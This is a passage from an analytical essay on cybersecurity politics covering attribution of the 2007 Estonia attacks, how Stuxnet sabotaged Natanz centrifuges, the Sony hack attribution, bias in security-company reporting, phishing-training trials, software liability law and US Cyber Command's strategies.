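Attribution, or establishing who carried out a cyberattack, mostly failed in Estonia. Estonian officials said at first that they had traced attacks to internet addresses in President Putin's administration, and Foreign Minister Urmas Paet publicly accused Russia. Russian officials denied it and said that hackers could have misused those addresses to spoil relations with Estonia. The second round of attacks came through botnets, with traffic reported from about 50 countries, including Peru, Vietnam and the United States. Arbor's data suggested a loose federation of separate attacks with no single government agency in charge, according to IT Pro's *DDoS attacks on Estonia "not from Kremlin"*.

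NATO StratCom COE found that the vast majority of the malicious traffic was of Russian-language origin and showed signs of a political motive. That is equally consistent with a government organizing the attacks, encouraging them, or letting them happen. In January 2008 an Estonian court convicted Dmitri Galushkevich, a 20-year-old student from Estonia's Russian-speaking minority, of attacking the website of the prime minister's party. He was fined 17,500 kroons, or roughly $1,600, and nobody else was ever convicted.

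### The "first war in cyberspace" and what NATO did

The New York Times called the 2007 attacks on Estonia the "first real war in cyberspace" in an editorial. Hansen and Nissenbaum point out that people had already given that title to the Kosovo war and the Zapatista uprising in Mexico. Estonia's defence minister spoke of a national security situation, and the head of its cyber defence committee called the attacks a kind of terrorism. Linnar Viik, a government adviser, said they were an attempt to take the country "back to the Stone Age".

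Hansen and Nissenbaum found all the connections their theory predicts in the Estonian case. Speakers linked the failed websites to Estonia's independence from Russia. Foreign readers could picture being locked out of their bank accounts, and computer experts supplied alarming figures, including a claim that the attacks had infected a quarter of the world's computers. The comparison with terrorism led some commentators to ask whether al-Qaeda might do the same. It also left little room in the international coverage for any grievances Russian-speaking Estonians may have had.

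Estonia had joined NATO in 2004. Under Article 5 of the alliance's treaty, members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Estonian officials could not persuade their allies that the article applied, and the defence minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, complained that NATO did not define cyberattacks as a clear military action. The allies had good reason to hold back, because there was no accepted evidence of an order from Moscow and the damage was slight. James Lewis, the critic of the "cyber Pearl Harbor" image, ridiculed the idea that Estonia had been brought to its knees.

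NATO, the European Union and the Pentagon sent specialists. Within a year NATO had adopted a cyber defence policy, set up an authority to manage it and backed the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn. It also widened its aims, from protecting its own encrypted communications to helping protect its members' open networks. Hansen and Nissenbaum therefore call the Estonian case an at least partially successful securitization. Allied governments accepted that the attacks were a security matter but refused the most drastic measure. Hansen and Nissenbaum think fifteen years of disaster scenarios helped Estonia, because the attacks seemed like a small instance of something people already expected.

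Estonia proposed the Tallinn centre in 2004, three years before the 2007 attacks, but the attacks probably made other NATO members more willing to pay for it. Seven countries founded it in May 2008 to do research, training and exercises; it does not command forces. In 2014 NATO's leaders declared that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, and that they would decide case by case.

The centre is best known for the *Tallinn Manual* (2013), for which it brought together a group of international lawyers to set out how existing law on the use of force and armed conflict applies to cyber operations. The manual gives the lawyers' own opinions and is not NATO policy. They agreed that the operations against Estonia, which had been called the "first war in cyberspace", were not an armed attack that would have justified force in self-defence, and that the laws of war had not applied to them.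 Some of the lawyers thought Stuxnet had reached the level of an armed attack, because it had broken machines.

### How Stuxnet worked

Iran enriches uranium at Natanz by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, which separate the lighter form from the heavier one. The plant used the IR-1, an obsolete European design that broke often. Engineers grouped the centrifuges into cascades of 164 and ran them with Siemens industrial controllers, small computers that open valves and set motor speeds. The controllers had no internet connection.

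The German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner wrote the most detailed account of the sabotage, *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). He explains that the attackers got past the plant's isolation through its contractors, who had weaker security and sooner or later carried their laptops and USB sticks inside and plugged them in. An early version of Stuxnet travelled in project files for the Siemens programming software. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues report in *Stuxnet 0.5* that this version was in circulation by November 2007 and in development two years before that. The version that spread in 2009 could copy itself between Windows computers over local networks and USB sticks. The American government's ICS-CERT noted in its *Primary Stuxnet Advisory* that it used four zero-days. It also used stolen digital certificates to look like legitimate software.

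The security company Symantec traced 12,000 Stuxnet infections to five organizations in Iran, according to MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011). By September 2010 the worm had reached more than 100,000 computers worldwide, over 60,000 of them in Iran. It did not affect the machinery in most places it reached, because it attacked only controllers with a specific configuration.

Langner stresses that once Stuxnet was on the controllers, it used the Siemens products' ordinary features to replace the plant's instructions with its own. It needed no zero-days for this step. A company can patch a bug in days or weeks, but changing a controller's design may take years.

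The early version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges by closing valves so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out, which put extra stress on the rotors. Before closing the valves, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it replayed in a loop during the attack so that operators saw nothing unusual.

The later version of Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges by changing their speed. An IR-1 normally spins at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. Stuxnet set the motors to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later, it set them to 120 and then back to normal, over fifty minutes. A rotor shakes at certain critical speeds and can break each time it passes through them.

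The speed attack hid itself by suspending the controller's normal program. Nothing then updated the speed figures in the controller's memory, so any screen that read them would have gone on showing the last normal value. Because the speed hardly ever changes in normal operation, a frozen number looked right. Langner notes that staff could still have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down and starting up again if they had taken off their ear protectors. Many accounts wrongly describe the speed attack as also playing back recorded readings. Langner calls this the most common technical mistake about Stuxnet, and Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, still combines the two attacks in this way.

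### How much damage it did

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant, more than a tenth of the plant's peak of 8,692. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, worked this out from international nuclear inspectors' reports. Officials close to the inspectors said around ten per cent of the centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year, so Iran seems to have lost more than a normal year's worth in a few months.

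Stuxnet is a good but unproven explanation for the centrifuge losses. Its code lists a normal motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, almost exactly that of the IR-1 centrifuge, and the highest speed it commanded is close to the point at which the rotor's aluminium tube would fly apart. But the rotors may not have reached the commanded speeds. The fifteen-minute speed-up may have been too short to reach the highest, and the fifty-minute slowdown may have reduced rotor speed by less than a fifth. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the motor controls that Stuxnet searched for, and a bad batch of centrifuges might also have caused the losses. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only that foreign software had created problems for a "limited number" of centrifuges.

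Iran's production of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were breaking. In a February 2011 update, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*, the same researchers wrote that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the stockpile at 839 kilograms in 2008 and 8,271 in 2013.

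Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from two years (Langner) to less than three months (Slayton 2017, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*). They differ so much partly because nobody knows how fast the programme would have advanced without the sabotage. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) called the evidence of any impact circumstantial and argued that the 2009 version may have helped Iran on balance.

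Langner does not consider the modest damage a failure. Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010, so destroying every working machine at once would have delayed it only slightly longer and would have exposed the operation. Slow, unexplained breakage also made Iranian engineers doubt their own competence. The code gives some support to Langner's view. It shows that the attackers held back, since they could easily have switched off the plant's protection system during the speed attack and did not, but it doesn't show whether this restraint was effective.

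### What Stuxnet proved

Before Stuxnet, engineers had shown under controlled conditions that code could damage machinery. Stuxnet did this "in the wild", as Segal puts it in *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet*, and so answered the sceptics who thought that hackers could only damage data. Scholars disagree about whether it also showed that such attacks are easy. Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, lists three who used Stuxnet to argue that attack is easy and four who used it to argue that attack is hard.

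Many strategists believed that computers help weak countries against strong ones, that attack is easier than defence, and that anonymous attackers need not fear retaliation. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, argues that Stuxnet supports the opposite view. Two strong states used it against a weaker one. Turning software flaws into a working weapon was complicated, which gives defenders a better chance than people had assumed. Lindsay also argues that states find cyber sabotage most attractive when deterrence is working, that is, when they want to do some harm without starting an open war.

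Slayton tried to measure how difficult the attack was by estimating its costs to each side. The attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and Iran spent tens of millions on defence and recovery. The greatest expense was intelligence. To break a centrifuge without being noticed, the attackers had to know how Iranian engineers set and controlled the pressure. Engineers tend to pass on such knowledge without writing it down, so spies have to get it from people, which is slow and risky. Langner, who disagrees with Slayton on much else, concluded that the attackers must also have built a working cascade and tested the program on it with real uranium gas.

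Slayton describes these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, so a tenfold error on either side could close the gap. Slayton also points out that the high cost did not deter anyone. Both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear programme at about $10 billion a year, far more than a few hundred million. The cost argument therefore suggests that attacks like Stuxnet will be rare, but it doesn't rule them out.

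The main reply to Lindsay and Slayton is that later attackers could mount a similar attack for less. Langner estimated that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack (Schneier 2013, *More on Stuxnet*), and an attacker who wants a blackout doesn't need to hide it. Some targets are also less unusual than a secret uranium plant. Power stations and chemical works around the world buy standard equipment from a handful of suppliers, so what an attacker learns about one may work on many. Brandon Valeriano made a related objection, that Stuxnet was probably an outlier. Slayton answered that people study the Cuban missile crisis because it mattered, not because it was typical. That justifies studying Stuxnet, but it doesn't show that the next attack will cost as much. Attackers caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, so Stuxnet was not the last cyber attack with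 physical effects, whatever the later ones cost.

It is also unclear how much Stuxnet changed people's minds. Dunn Cavelty (2017) found that the general image of the cyber threat had been stable since the late 1990s and that Stuxnet did not substantially alter it, but Aanonsen calls Stuxnet a paradigm shift. They are mostly discussing different things. The attack that officials feared in 2011 was much the same as the one in RAND's exercises, while Aanonsen describes a new body of academic work that presented cyber operations as a useful tool for states, somewhere between diplomacy and bombing. Events at Natanz modestly supported this idea. According to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, a fire there in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the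 site.

### The governments that gave the warnings

In Estonia, the victims called three weeks of website failures a war and asked their allies for help. After Stuxnet hit Natanz, the attackers did not publicly acknowledge the attack, and Iran's government played down the damage. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organization, said Iran had caught the virus before it could do harm. The talk of cyber war over Stuxnet therefore came mostly from third parties, though some came from officials of one of the countries that had made the virus.

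In June 2012 The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) reported, based on interviews with participants, that the operation had begun under President Bush with the code name Olympic Games, and that President Obama ordered more attacks even after the program had escaped onto the internet. The newspaper blamed the escape on a programming error. Langner thinks this is technically impossible because the infected controllers did not contain the part of Stuxnet that spreads. He believes contractors carried it to their other clients. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) noted that The Washington Post had separately reported that American and Israeli experts made the program.

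In 2010, ICS-CERT, part of the Department of Homeland Security, published an advisory telling American companies how to protect themselves from Stuxnet, a program that other parts of their own government had helped to write. Albright and colleagues worried that hostile countries might now feel justified in attacking American facilities, perhaps with a modified copy. Lewis (2012) was less worried, arguing in *In Defense of Stuxnet* that sabotage is not always an act of war and that calling Stuxnet cyber war was an exaggeration.

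Leon Panetta was director of the CIA when Stuxnet escaped, and he attended the White House meeting about how to respond, according to The Irish Times' *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*. Two years later, as Secretary of Defense, he gave his "cyber Pearl Harbor" speech. One of his main examples was the computer-wiping virus Shamoon, which American officials blamed on Iran. Aanonsen describes Iran's turn to such destructive software as part of the aftermath of Stuxnet. Panetta had good reason to believe that code could wreck machinery, and he was in a position to know how many years of spying and testing it had taken. That information would have helped his listeners judge the danger, but the operation was secret.

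## How experts gained authority and users were given responsibility

Panetta's listeners had to take his word for what he knew, and most people have to trust experts in the same way about who carried out a cyberattack. Technification, the presentation of an issue as a technical matter for experts, matters a great deal in attribution because naming an attacker can lead to sanctions or retaliation. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, a technical finding became a political accusation.

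### Who hacked Sony

In November 2014 a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace stole emails, scripts and staff records from Sony Pictures and made thousands of its computers unusable. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a CIA plot to kill North Korea's leader. *US accuses North Korea of Sony hack* (Stumme, 2014) reports that the hackers threatened to attack cinemas and invoked 11 September 2001. Large chains refused to show the film, and Sony cancelled its Christmas Day release.

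Private researchers who examined the malware thought it pointed to North Korea. The FBI was more careful at first. On 9 December, Joe Demarest of its cyber division said there was "no attribution to North Korea at this point", according to Reuters' *FBI official says no attribution to N Korea in Sony hack probe*.

Ten days later the FBI blamed the North Korean government, giving three technical grounds in a statement archived as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*. The program that wiped Sony's data shared lines of code and deletion methods with malware that the FBI knew North Koreans had written. The program also contained internet addresses that had been in contact with known North Korean ones. The tools resembled those North Korea had used against South Korean banks and media in 2013. The FBI withheld the rest of its evidence to protect "sensitive sources and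 methods".

All three grounds assume that North Korea wrote the older malware, used the older addresses and attacked the South Korean banks. The FBI gave no evidence for any of these earlier attributions. Outside specialists could compare the code, but programmers copy, sell and steal code, so a match doesn't prove who used it. American officials nevertheless warned the same day that those responsible would face punishment, while a North Korean envoy denied involvement. President Obama imposed new sanctions two weeks later.

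Some security specialists still doubted the attribution. The FBI's director, James Comey, answered them in a speech on 7 January 2015, which *FBI director* (Hackett, 2015) printed in full. Comey said the hackers usually hid behind proxy servers, which make traffic seem to come from somewhere else, but several times "got sloppy" and connected directly from addresses that only North Koreans used. He said the FBI's behavioural analysts had compared the hackers' writing with that in earlier attacks, and a team from across the intelligence agencies had looked for other explanations and found none. Comey said the doubters "don't have the facts that I have".

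They didn't, and Comey was probably right about North Korea. The Benton Institute's *NSA Breached North Korean Networks Before Sony Attack, Officials Say*, a summary of reporting in The New York Times, describes how the National Security Agency began breaking into North Korea's networks in 2010, with help from South Korea and other allies. Publishing evidence from that source could have ended the agency's access. In 2018, more than three years after the sanctions, the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the attack, in a long complaint that gave outsiders much more to examine. In early 2015, the public could only decide whether to trust the FBI, and had little way to tell a correct accusation from a mistaken one made with the same confidence.

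### What security companies publish

Much of the public evidence about cyberattacks comes from companies that sell protection against them. These companies publish free reports about hacking groups and sell fuller reports and defensive services. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, in *A tale of two cybers*, collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018. Companies wrote 629 of them and independent research centres wrote the other 71. Only 82 of the company reports (13 per cent) discussed attacks on civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities, and only 22 made such attacks their main subject. Eight company reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. In 2018 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, detected infrastructure for such spyware in 51 countries.

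Maschmeyer and colleagues explain this by the reports' role as advertising. Clients can't easily measure whether one company protects a network better than another, so companies show their skill by analyzing impressive attacks. An attack is more likely to get a public report if it involves a new technique, a prominent victim and a notorious attacker. An attack that steals a Tibetan charity's passwords with a crude fake email has none of these, and the charity can't afford the company's services either. The choice of culprits also suits North American clients. When companies attributed attacks on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. Independent researchers also found campaigns by Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia.

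The 13 per cent figure does not prove bias on its own, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. Ronald Deibert also directs the Citizen Lab, which specializes in studying such attacks, and the three researchers acknowledge that independent reports have their own bias.

Their evidence about specific attackers is stronger. APT28 is the Russian military intelligence group that broke into the Democratic Party's network. Civil society made up 21 per cent of its targets in one campaign that the Citizen Lab studied, and 36 per cent in another that the company SecureWorks studied. Yet only 15 of 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two gave it priority. In another case, Trend Micro wrote that a group was focusing on government, health care, transport and high-tech industries, but did not discuss a domain name containing the word "tibetnews" that appeared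 in the technical data at the end of its report.

Officials and scholars who rely on these reports will tend to overlook the same victims the reports do. Maschmeyer and colleagues think this helps explain why Russia's operation against the 2016 election surprised so many of them. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that blackout scenarios had distracted everyone.

Doing without the companies would still be foolish, because someone has to take malware apart and few universities or charities can do it on a large scale. Companies also don't only expose their own governments' enemies. Their reports supplied most of the evidence about Stuxnet, an American and Israeli operation. Jon Lindsay relied mainly on such reports when he argued that cyber war was harder than officials claimed. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that public reporting was "a great and rich source of information",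 but that it missed a significant chunk of threatening activity. In the same article, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser suggested that government bodies fill the gap. Maschmeyer and colleagues doubt that this would work, because state security agencies are the main threat to civil society. The researchers would prefer that foundations pay for more independent research.

### The user as the weakest link

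Officials and employers gave ordinary computer users much less authority than experts but a good deal of responsibility. The European Union's 2013 cybersecurity strategy told individual citizens, along with companies and public authorities, to recognize a "shared responsibility" and protect themselves. Buse and Meissner quote this passage in *Much Ado About Hacking?*. To see what citizens could learn from the press, they analysed 581 articles about cyber threats published on six leading German, British and American newspaper websites from April 2017 to July 2018. The articles raised awareness of the threats but rarely discussed what readers could do about them, which is the information most likely to change behaviour if the psychologists who study fear appeals are right.

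Awareness campaigns concentrate on phishing, in which an attacker pretends to be someone trustworthy to get a password or persuade the reader to open a harmful link. Security professionals often call the user the "weakest link", and *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky et al., 2025) similarly describes people as the most vulnerable component of an organization's security. An employee who types a password into a fake page has made a mistake, but the damage also depends on the filter that let the email through, a login system that accepts a stolen password from anywhere, and how far an intruder can get from one account. Calling the employee the weakest link draws attention away from the people who designed and bought those systems.

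Security awareness training is now a multibillion-dollar business, and employers have reasons to provide it besides believing that it works. Rozema and Davis (2025) point out in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* that American health privacy rules require it, and that the payment card industry's standards and European data protection law require or encourage it.

### Whether phishing training works

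The usual method is embedded training, in which an employer sends its staff fake phishing emails and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. Early laboratory studies found that this helped. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that the training did not make them more resilient and could even make them more likely to fall for the next email.

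A bigger experiment followed at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian health care provider that urged its staff to "Be a Human Firewall". *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The provider randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each person one fake email in each of eight months in 2023. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a lesson, which was either static or interactive and either generic or adapted to the email.

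On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients fell for a fake password notice, while 30.8 per cent fell for a fake change to the vacation policy. Trained staff fell for the vacation email about as often as untrained staff. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of all employees clicked at least once.

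More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of failing a later test, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think the interactive lesson itself probably helped somewhat, because people who finished a static lesson did no better than those who abandoned it.

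The researchers also found no link between how recently employees had taken the compulsory annual security course and how often they clicked. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the researchers had no comparable group of employees who had never taken the course.

Between December 2024 and April 2025, Rozema and Davis ran a later trial with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. They randomly assigned staff to recorded lectures, to lectures followed by interactive exercises, or to no training until the study was over. Each person then received one fake email. Neither kind of training had a significant effect on how often people clicked or reported the email. Difficulty again mattered more, with click rates rising from 7 per cent for easy emails to 15 per cent for hard ones. The company allowed only a small control group because most staff had to complete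 training to comply with regulations, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

The best recent evidence that training does work comes from Tóth and colleagues, who studied more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies during 2024. Anyone who failed a phishing test had to finish a short course before going back to work. Unsafe responses fell from 8.5 per cent in January to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last quarter. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, and the emails varied from month to month, so easier emails could account for some of the fall. The researchers also found that about 70 per cent of people who failed once never failed again, which they credit to the training. But someone who clicks on one fake email in twenty would have a 77 per cent chance of avoiding the next five even if they had learned nothing. Compulsory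 lessons may well work better than optional ones, but establishing that would require a randomized trial.

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tried to compensate statistically for the lack of a control group. They analysed 17 fake phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for everyone else. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson that followed raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Lessons with an emotional appeal or clear instructions for reporting suspicious emails largely removed this effect. Since everyone who clicked also saw a lesson, the study can't fully separate the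 effect of the lesson from that of the click.

Users seem to be more useful when employers ask them to report attacks. Lain and colleagues found that a large company could detect new phishing campaigns quickly from its employees' reports, and that this took an acceptable amount of staff time. When Rozema and Davis broke their results down by email and training group, they found that in 36 to 55 per cent of cases, someone had reported the email before anyone clicked. An alert security team can then delete the email from everyone else's inbox.

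An attacker who sends a typical fake email to 1,000 people might get 100 clicks. A reduction like the one in San Diego would leave about 83, and the attacker may need only one.

### Security by design

A better-designed login can make many of those clicks harmless. A passkey, for example, replaces the password with a secret key stored on the user's device, which works only with the website where the user registered it. A fake site at a slightly different address gets nothing it can use, even if it fools the visitor. Security by design means manufacturers build in such protections and turn them on by default, so customers don't have to find or buy them separately.

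Many supporters also want manufacturers to pay when they fail to do this. Software licences have long disclaimed almost all liability, leaving customers to bear the cost of flaws they could neither see nor repair. In March 2023, twenty years after the Bush administration told Americans to secure their own part of cyberspace, the Biden administration proposed in its cybersecurity strategy to shift the burden to the companies best able to carry it. It asked Congress to make software makers liable if they neglected reasonable precautions, but Congress did not pass such a law. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a voluntary government pledge to reduce default passwords and whole classes of software flaws, among other goals. In January 2026, the Trump administration withdrew a rule that required federal suppliers to formally attest to secure development practices, and let each agency decide what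 to ask for.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has made security by design compulsory for most hardware and software sold there. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are using, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027 they must also ship products with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product under liability law. It lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data. A hospital or bank can't use it to recover business losses, so victims will still bear much of the cost of a large attack.

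Opponents of liability argue that no one can write complex software without flaws, that courts would struggle to define reasonable care, and that large companies can absorb the legal costs more easily than small ones. Car makers face similar problems and are still liable for defective brakes, although brakes rarely have to withstand sabotage. A more practical worry is that manufacturers will produce paperwork instead of safer products. This has already happened to some extent with phishing training, which many employers provide because a rule requires it. The Cyber Resilience Act at least requires changes to the products themselves, and European legislators negotiated it publicly as an ordinary consumer protection law, without emergency powers.

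## The growth of military cyber commands

The United States had spent fourteen years building a military command for cyberspace by the time the European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in 2024. It created the command partly in response to an infected flash drive.

### From a flash drive to a combatant command

In 2008 someone at a base in the Middle East plugged a removable drive into a military laptop and infected it with agent.btz, a worm that copied itself between drives and computers. The worm spread through the network of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, and reached both classified and unclassified systems. The Pentagon temporarily banned removable drives and took nearly 14 months to remove the worm, an effort it called Operation Buckshot Yankee.

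William Lynn, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, disclosed the breach in a magazine article two years later. The Associated Press (2010) quoted him calling it the most significant breach of American military computers ever and "an important wake-up call". Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency and wrote that data "could be transferred" from the infected systems to servers under foreign control. Threatpost, a security news site, went further and reported that data had been transferred. It also described the worm as a reported variant of an older, well-known one. Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* reports that some insiders questioned the attribution. In 2014 the security company Kaspersky found that a spying program linked to Russia used the same encryption key as agent.btz, which fits Lynn's account but doesn't prove it. The clean-up went so badly that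 it helped persuade the Pentagon to reorganize its network defences.

Cyber Command started work in May 2010 at Fort Meade in Maryland, beside the National Security Agency (NSA). It combined a unit that defended military networks with one that planned attacks on other countries' networks. General Keith Alexander led both organizations, which was practical because the NSA already had people who could break into foreign networks.

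At first, the command's job was to protect the military's own networks. In Defense One's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010), Lynn says that the Department of Homeland Security was responsible for civilian government and commercial networks and that the military would follow its lead. The Defense Department and Homeland Security signed a cyber security agreement that October. By then, according to Pellerin's *Cyberspace is the new domain of warfare*, defence officials were ready to treat cyberspace as an area of war alongside land, sea, air and space.

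In 2012, the year of Panetta's "cyber Pearl Harbor" speech, the Pentagon authorized a Cyber Mission Force, which it planned to build up to 133 teams and about 6,200 people. Some teams defend military networks, others support commanders in the field, and those in the Cyber National Mission Force defend the country against foreign hackers. Cyber Command was part of Strategic Command until May 2018, when its promotion, announced the year before, took effect and its commander began reporting directly to the Secretary of Defense.

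### The rules of 2018

In 2012 President Obama signed a directive requiring presidential approval for any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences. Other departments, such as State and Justice, could object before the president decided. In August 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with a secret memorandum that let the Secretary of Defense approve many more operations. That month he also signed a defence act in which Congress classed secret military cyber operations as a "traditional military activity". This exempted them from the American legal requirement that the president sign a formal finding before a covert action.

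*White House Announces The 2026 Cyber Strategy For America*, by the consultancy Forrester, credits the 2018 act and a new Pentagon strategy with making more aggressive operations possible. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, also traced its present posture to 2018 in a speech reported by Otto (2026) in *Pentagon cyber chief*.

In the Copenhagen School's terms, offensive hacking went from an exceptional measure to a routine one. It did not return to ordinary politics, because the memorandum that governs it is still secret.

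### What operators do under each strategy

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack, and one way to do this is to threaten punishment. To prepare, an operator might break into a foreign power company and maintain access, doing nothing more unless ordered to retaliate. Deterrence can also work by denial, which means strengthening networks at home until attacking them seems pointless. Threats of punishment are poorly suited to cyberspace because attribution takes time, demonstrating a capability lets a rival fix the flaw it exploits, and few intrusions are serious enough to make retaliation believable.

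"Defend forward", a phrase from the 2018 Pentagon strategy, means acting on networks outside the United States before an attack arrives. In the mildest version, called hunt forward, a team travels to a country at its government's invitation, searches its networks for intruders and brings back samples of the intruders' software. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told senators that such teams had deployed more than a hundred times to over 30 countries in recent years. The command often publishes the samples so that security companies can block them. In a more aggressive version, operators break into the hackers' servers to copy their tools or disable them.

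Persistent engagement means doing this all the time instead of waiting for a crisis. The political scientist Richard Harknett and colleagues supplied much of the theory. They argue that states are always in contact in cyberspace and always have flaws to exploit, so a state that holds back until something terrible happens will lose a great deal through small intrusions. On this view, individual operations have to keep the other side busy repairing its own systems, but they don't have to frighten anyone.

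### Whether constant operations reduce attacks

During the American elections of November 2018, Cyber Command cut the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had flooded social media with false accounts in 2016. The vote passed without a comparable Russian operation, which is encouraging, but nobody outside Russia knows what the company had planned.

The 2020 attack on Trickbot is more informative because outsiders could see what followed. Trickbot was a botnet that ransomware gangs used to get into their victims' networks. Cyber Command sent the infected computers a false settings file that cut them off from their controllers, and Microsoft obtained court orders to take over servers. The operators began rebuilding almost at once, and within weeks a gang that had relied on Trickbot was attacking American hospitals. Supporters can say that the gang lost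 time and money, and that the theory predicts such a recovery, since effects fade and operations must continue. But if success and failure are both reasons for more operations, nobody can judge from results like these whether the strategy works.

The clearest failure of Cyber Command's "defend forward" strategy is the SolarWinds breach. Russian intelligence officers spent much of 2020 inside American government networks, and a private company, FireEye, found them after they had broken into its network too. No strategy can stop all espionage, but a presence in foreign networks should help to detect this kind of campaign.

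Officials mostly report counts of activity. Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) gives the largest count, and Rudd put the number of hunt-forward missions that year at more than two dozen. The missions may have done a lot of good, but these counts don't show how much.

Sutton (2026), in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, told the House Armed Services Committee that Chinese hackers had stayed in American infrastructure even after they were discovered, which she said showed the "undeterred nature" of China's efforts. She concluded that a purely defensive posture was "no longer sufficient", but the Pentagon had not had a purely defensive posture for eight years. China might have done more damage without American operations, and Harknett could reply that persistent engagement was never meant to deter anyone. But it was meant to make such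 campaigns harder to sustain, and by Sutton's account China has sustained them.

The operations could also cause attacks. Jason Healey of Columbia University pointed out in 2019 that constant contact might teach both sides restraint or provoke each to hit back harder, and that there was not yet enough evidence to tell which. *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* (Harknett, 2026) responds to a new critique by Healey and the political scientist Jack Snyder.

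A proper test would compare how many victims hacking groups had before and after Cyber Command disrupted them, with similar groups that it left alone as a control. Cyber Command could run this test, but outsiders can't because they don't know most of the targets. Even the operations that officials publicly claim are hard to check. For example, President Trump said a cyberattack caused the power cuts during the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Experts told CyberScoop that hackers may have been involved, but that the visible physical attacks could explain the blackout on their own.

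### One leader or two

Cyber Command and the NSA still share a leader, an arrangement known as the dual hat. Rudd, who has held both posts since early 2026, told senators that it allowed decisions "at the speed of war". The main objection is that the two organizations often have conflicting aims. A spy inside a network usually wants to stay unnoticed, while a soldier may want to shut the network down, which reveals the access. One general now settles such conflicts privately, whereas the Secretary of Defense or the president would hear both sides if each organization had its own leader.

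The Obama administration leaned towards giving the NSA and Cyber Command separate heads in 2016, but a 2022 review favoured keeping one head for both. Nextgov/FCW's *Rudd defends qualifications to lead NSA, Cyber Command at confirmation hearing* (2026) calls the shared post a frequent topic of debate. The post has another weakness, since one dismissal can leave both organizations without a permanent head. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA* reports that this happened when General Timothy Haugh was abruptly dismissed in April 2025, and that neither organization had a permanent head nine months later.

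### Other countries' forces and the British centre

Many countries have followed the United States, though the number depends on what one counts. *The Cyber Index* (2013), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, found 47 states that gave their armed forces some role in cyber security, up from 32 in its count a year earlier. Max Smeets, in *No Shortcuts* (2022), used a narrower test and found that more than forty states had publicly set up a military cyber command, but argued that few had the people, tools and organization to do much with it. Announcing a command is much easier than preparing an operation like Stuxnet, which takes years.

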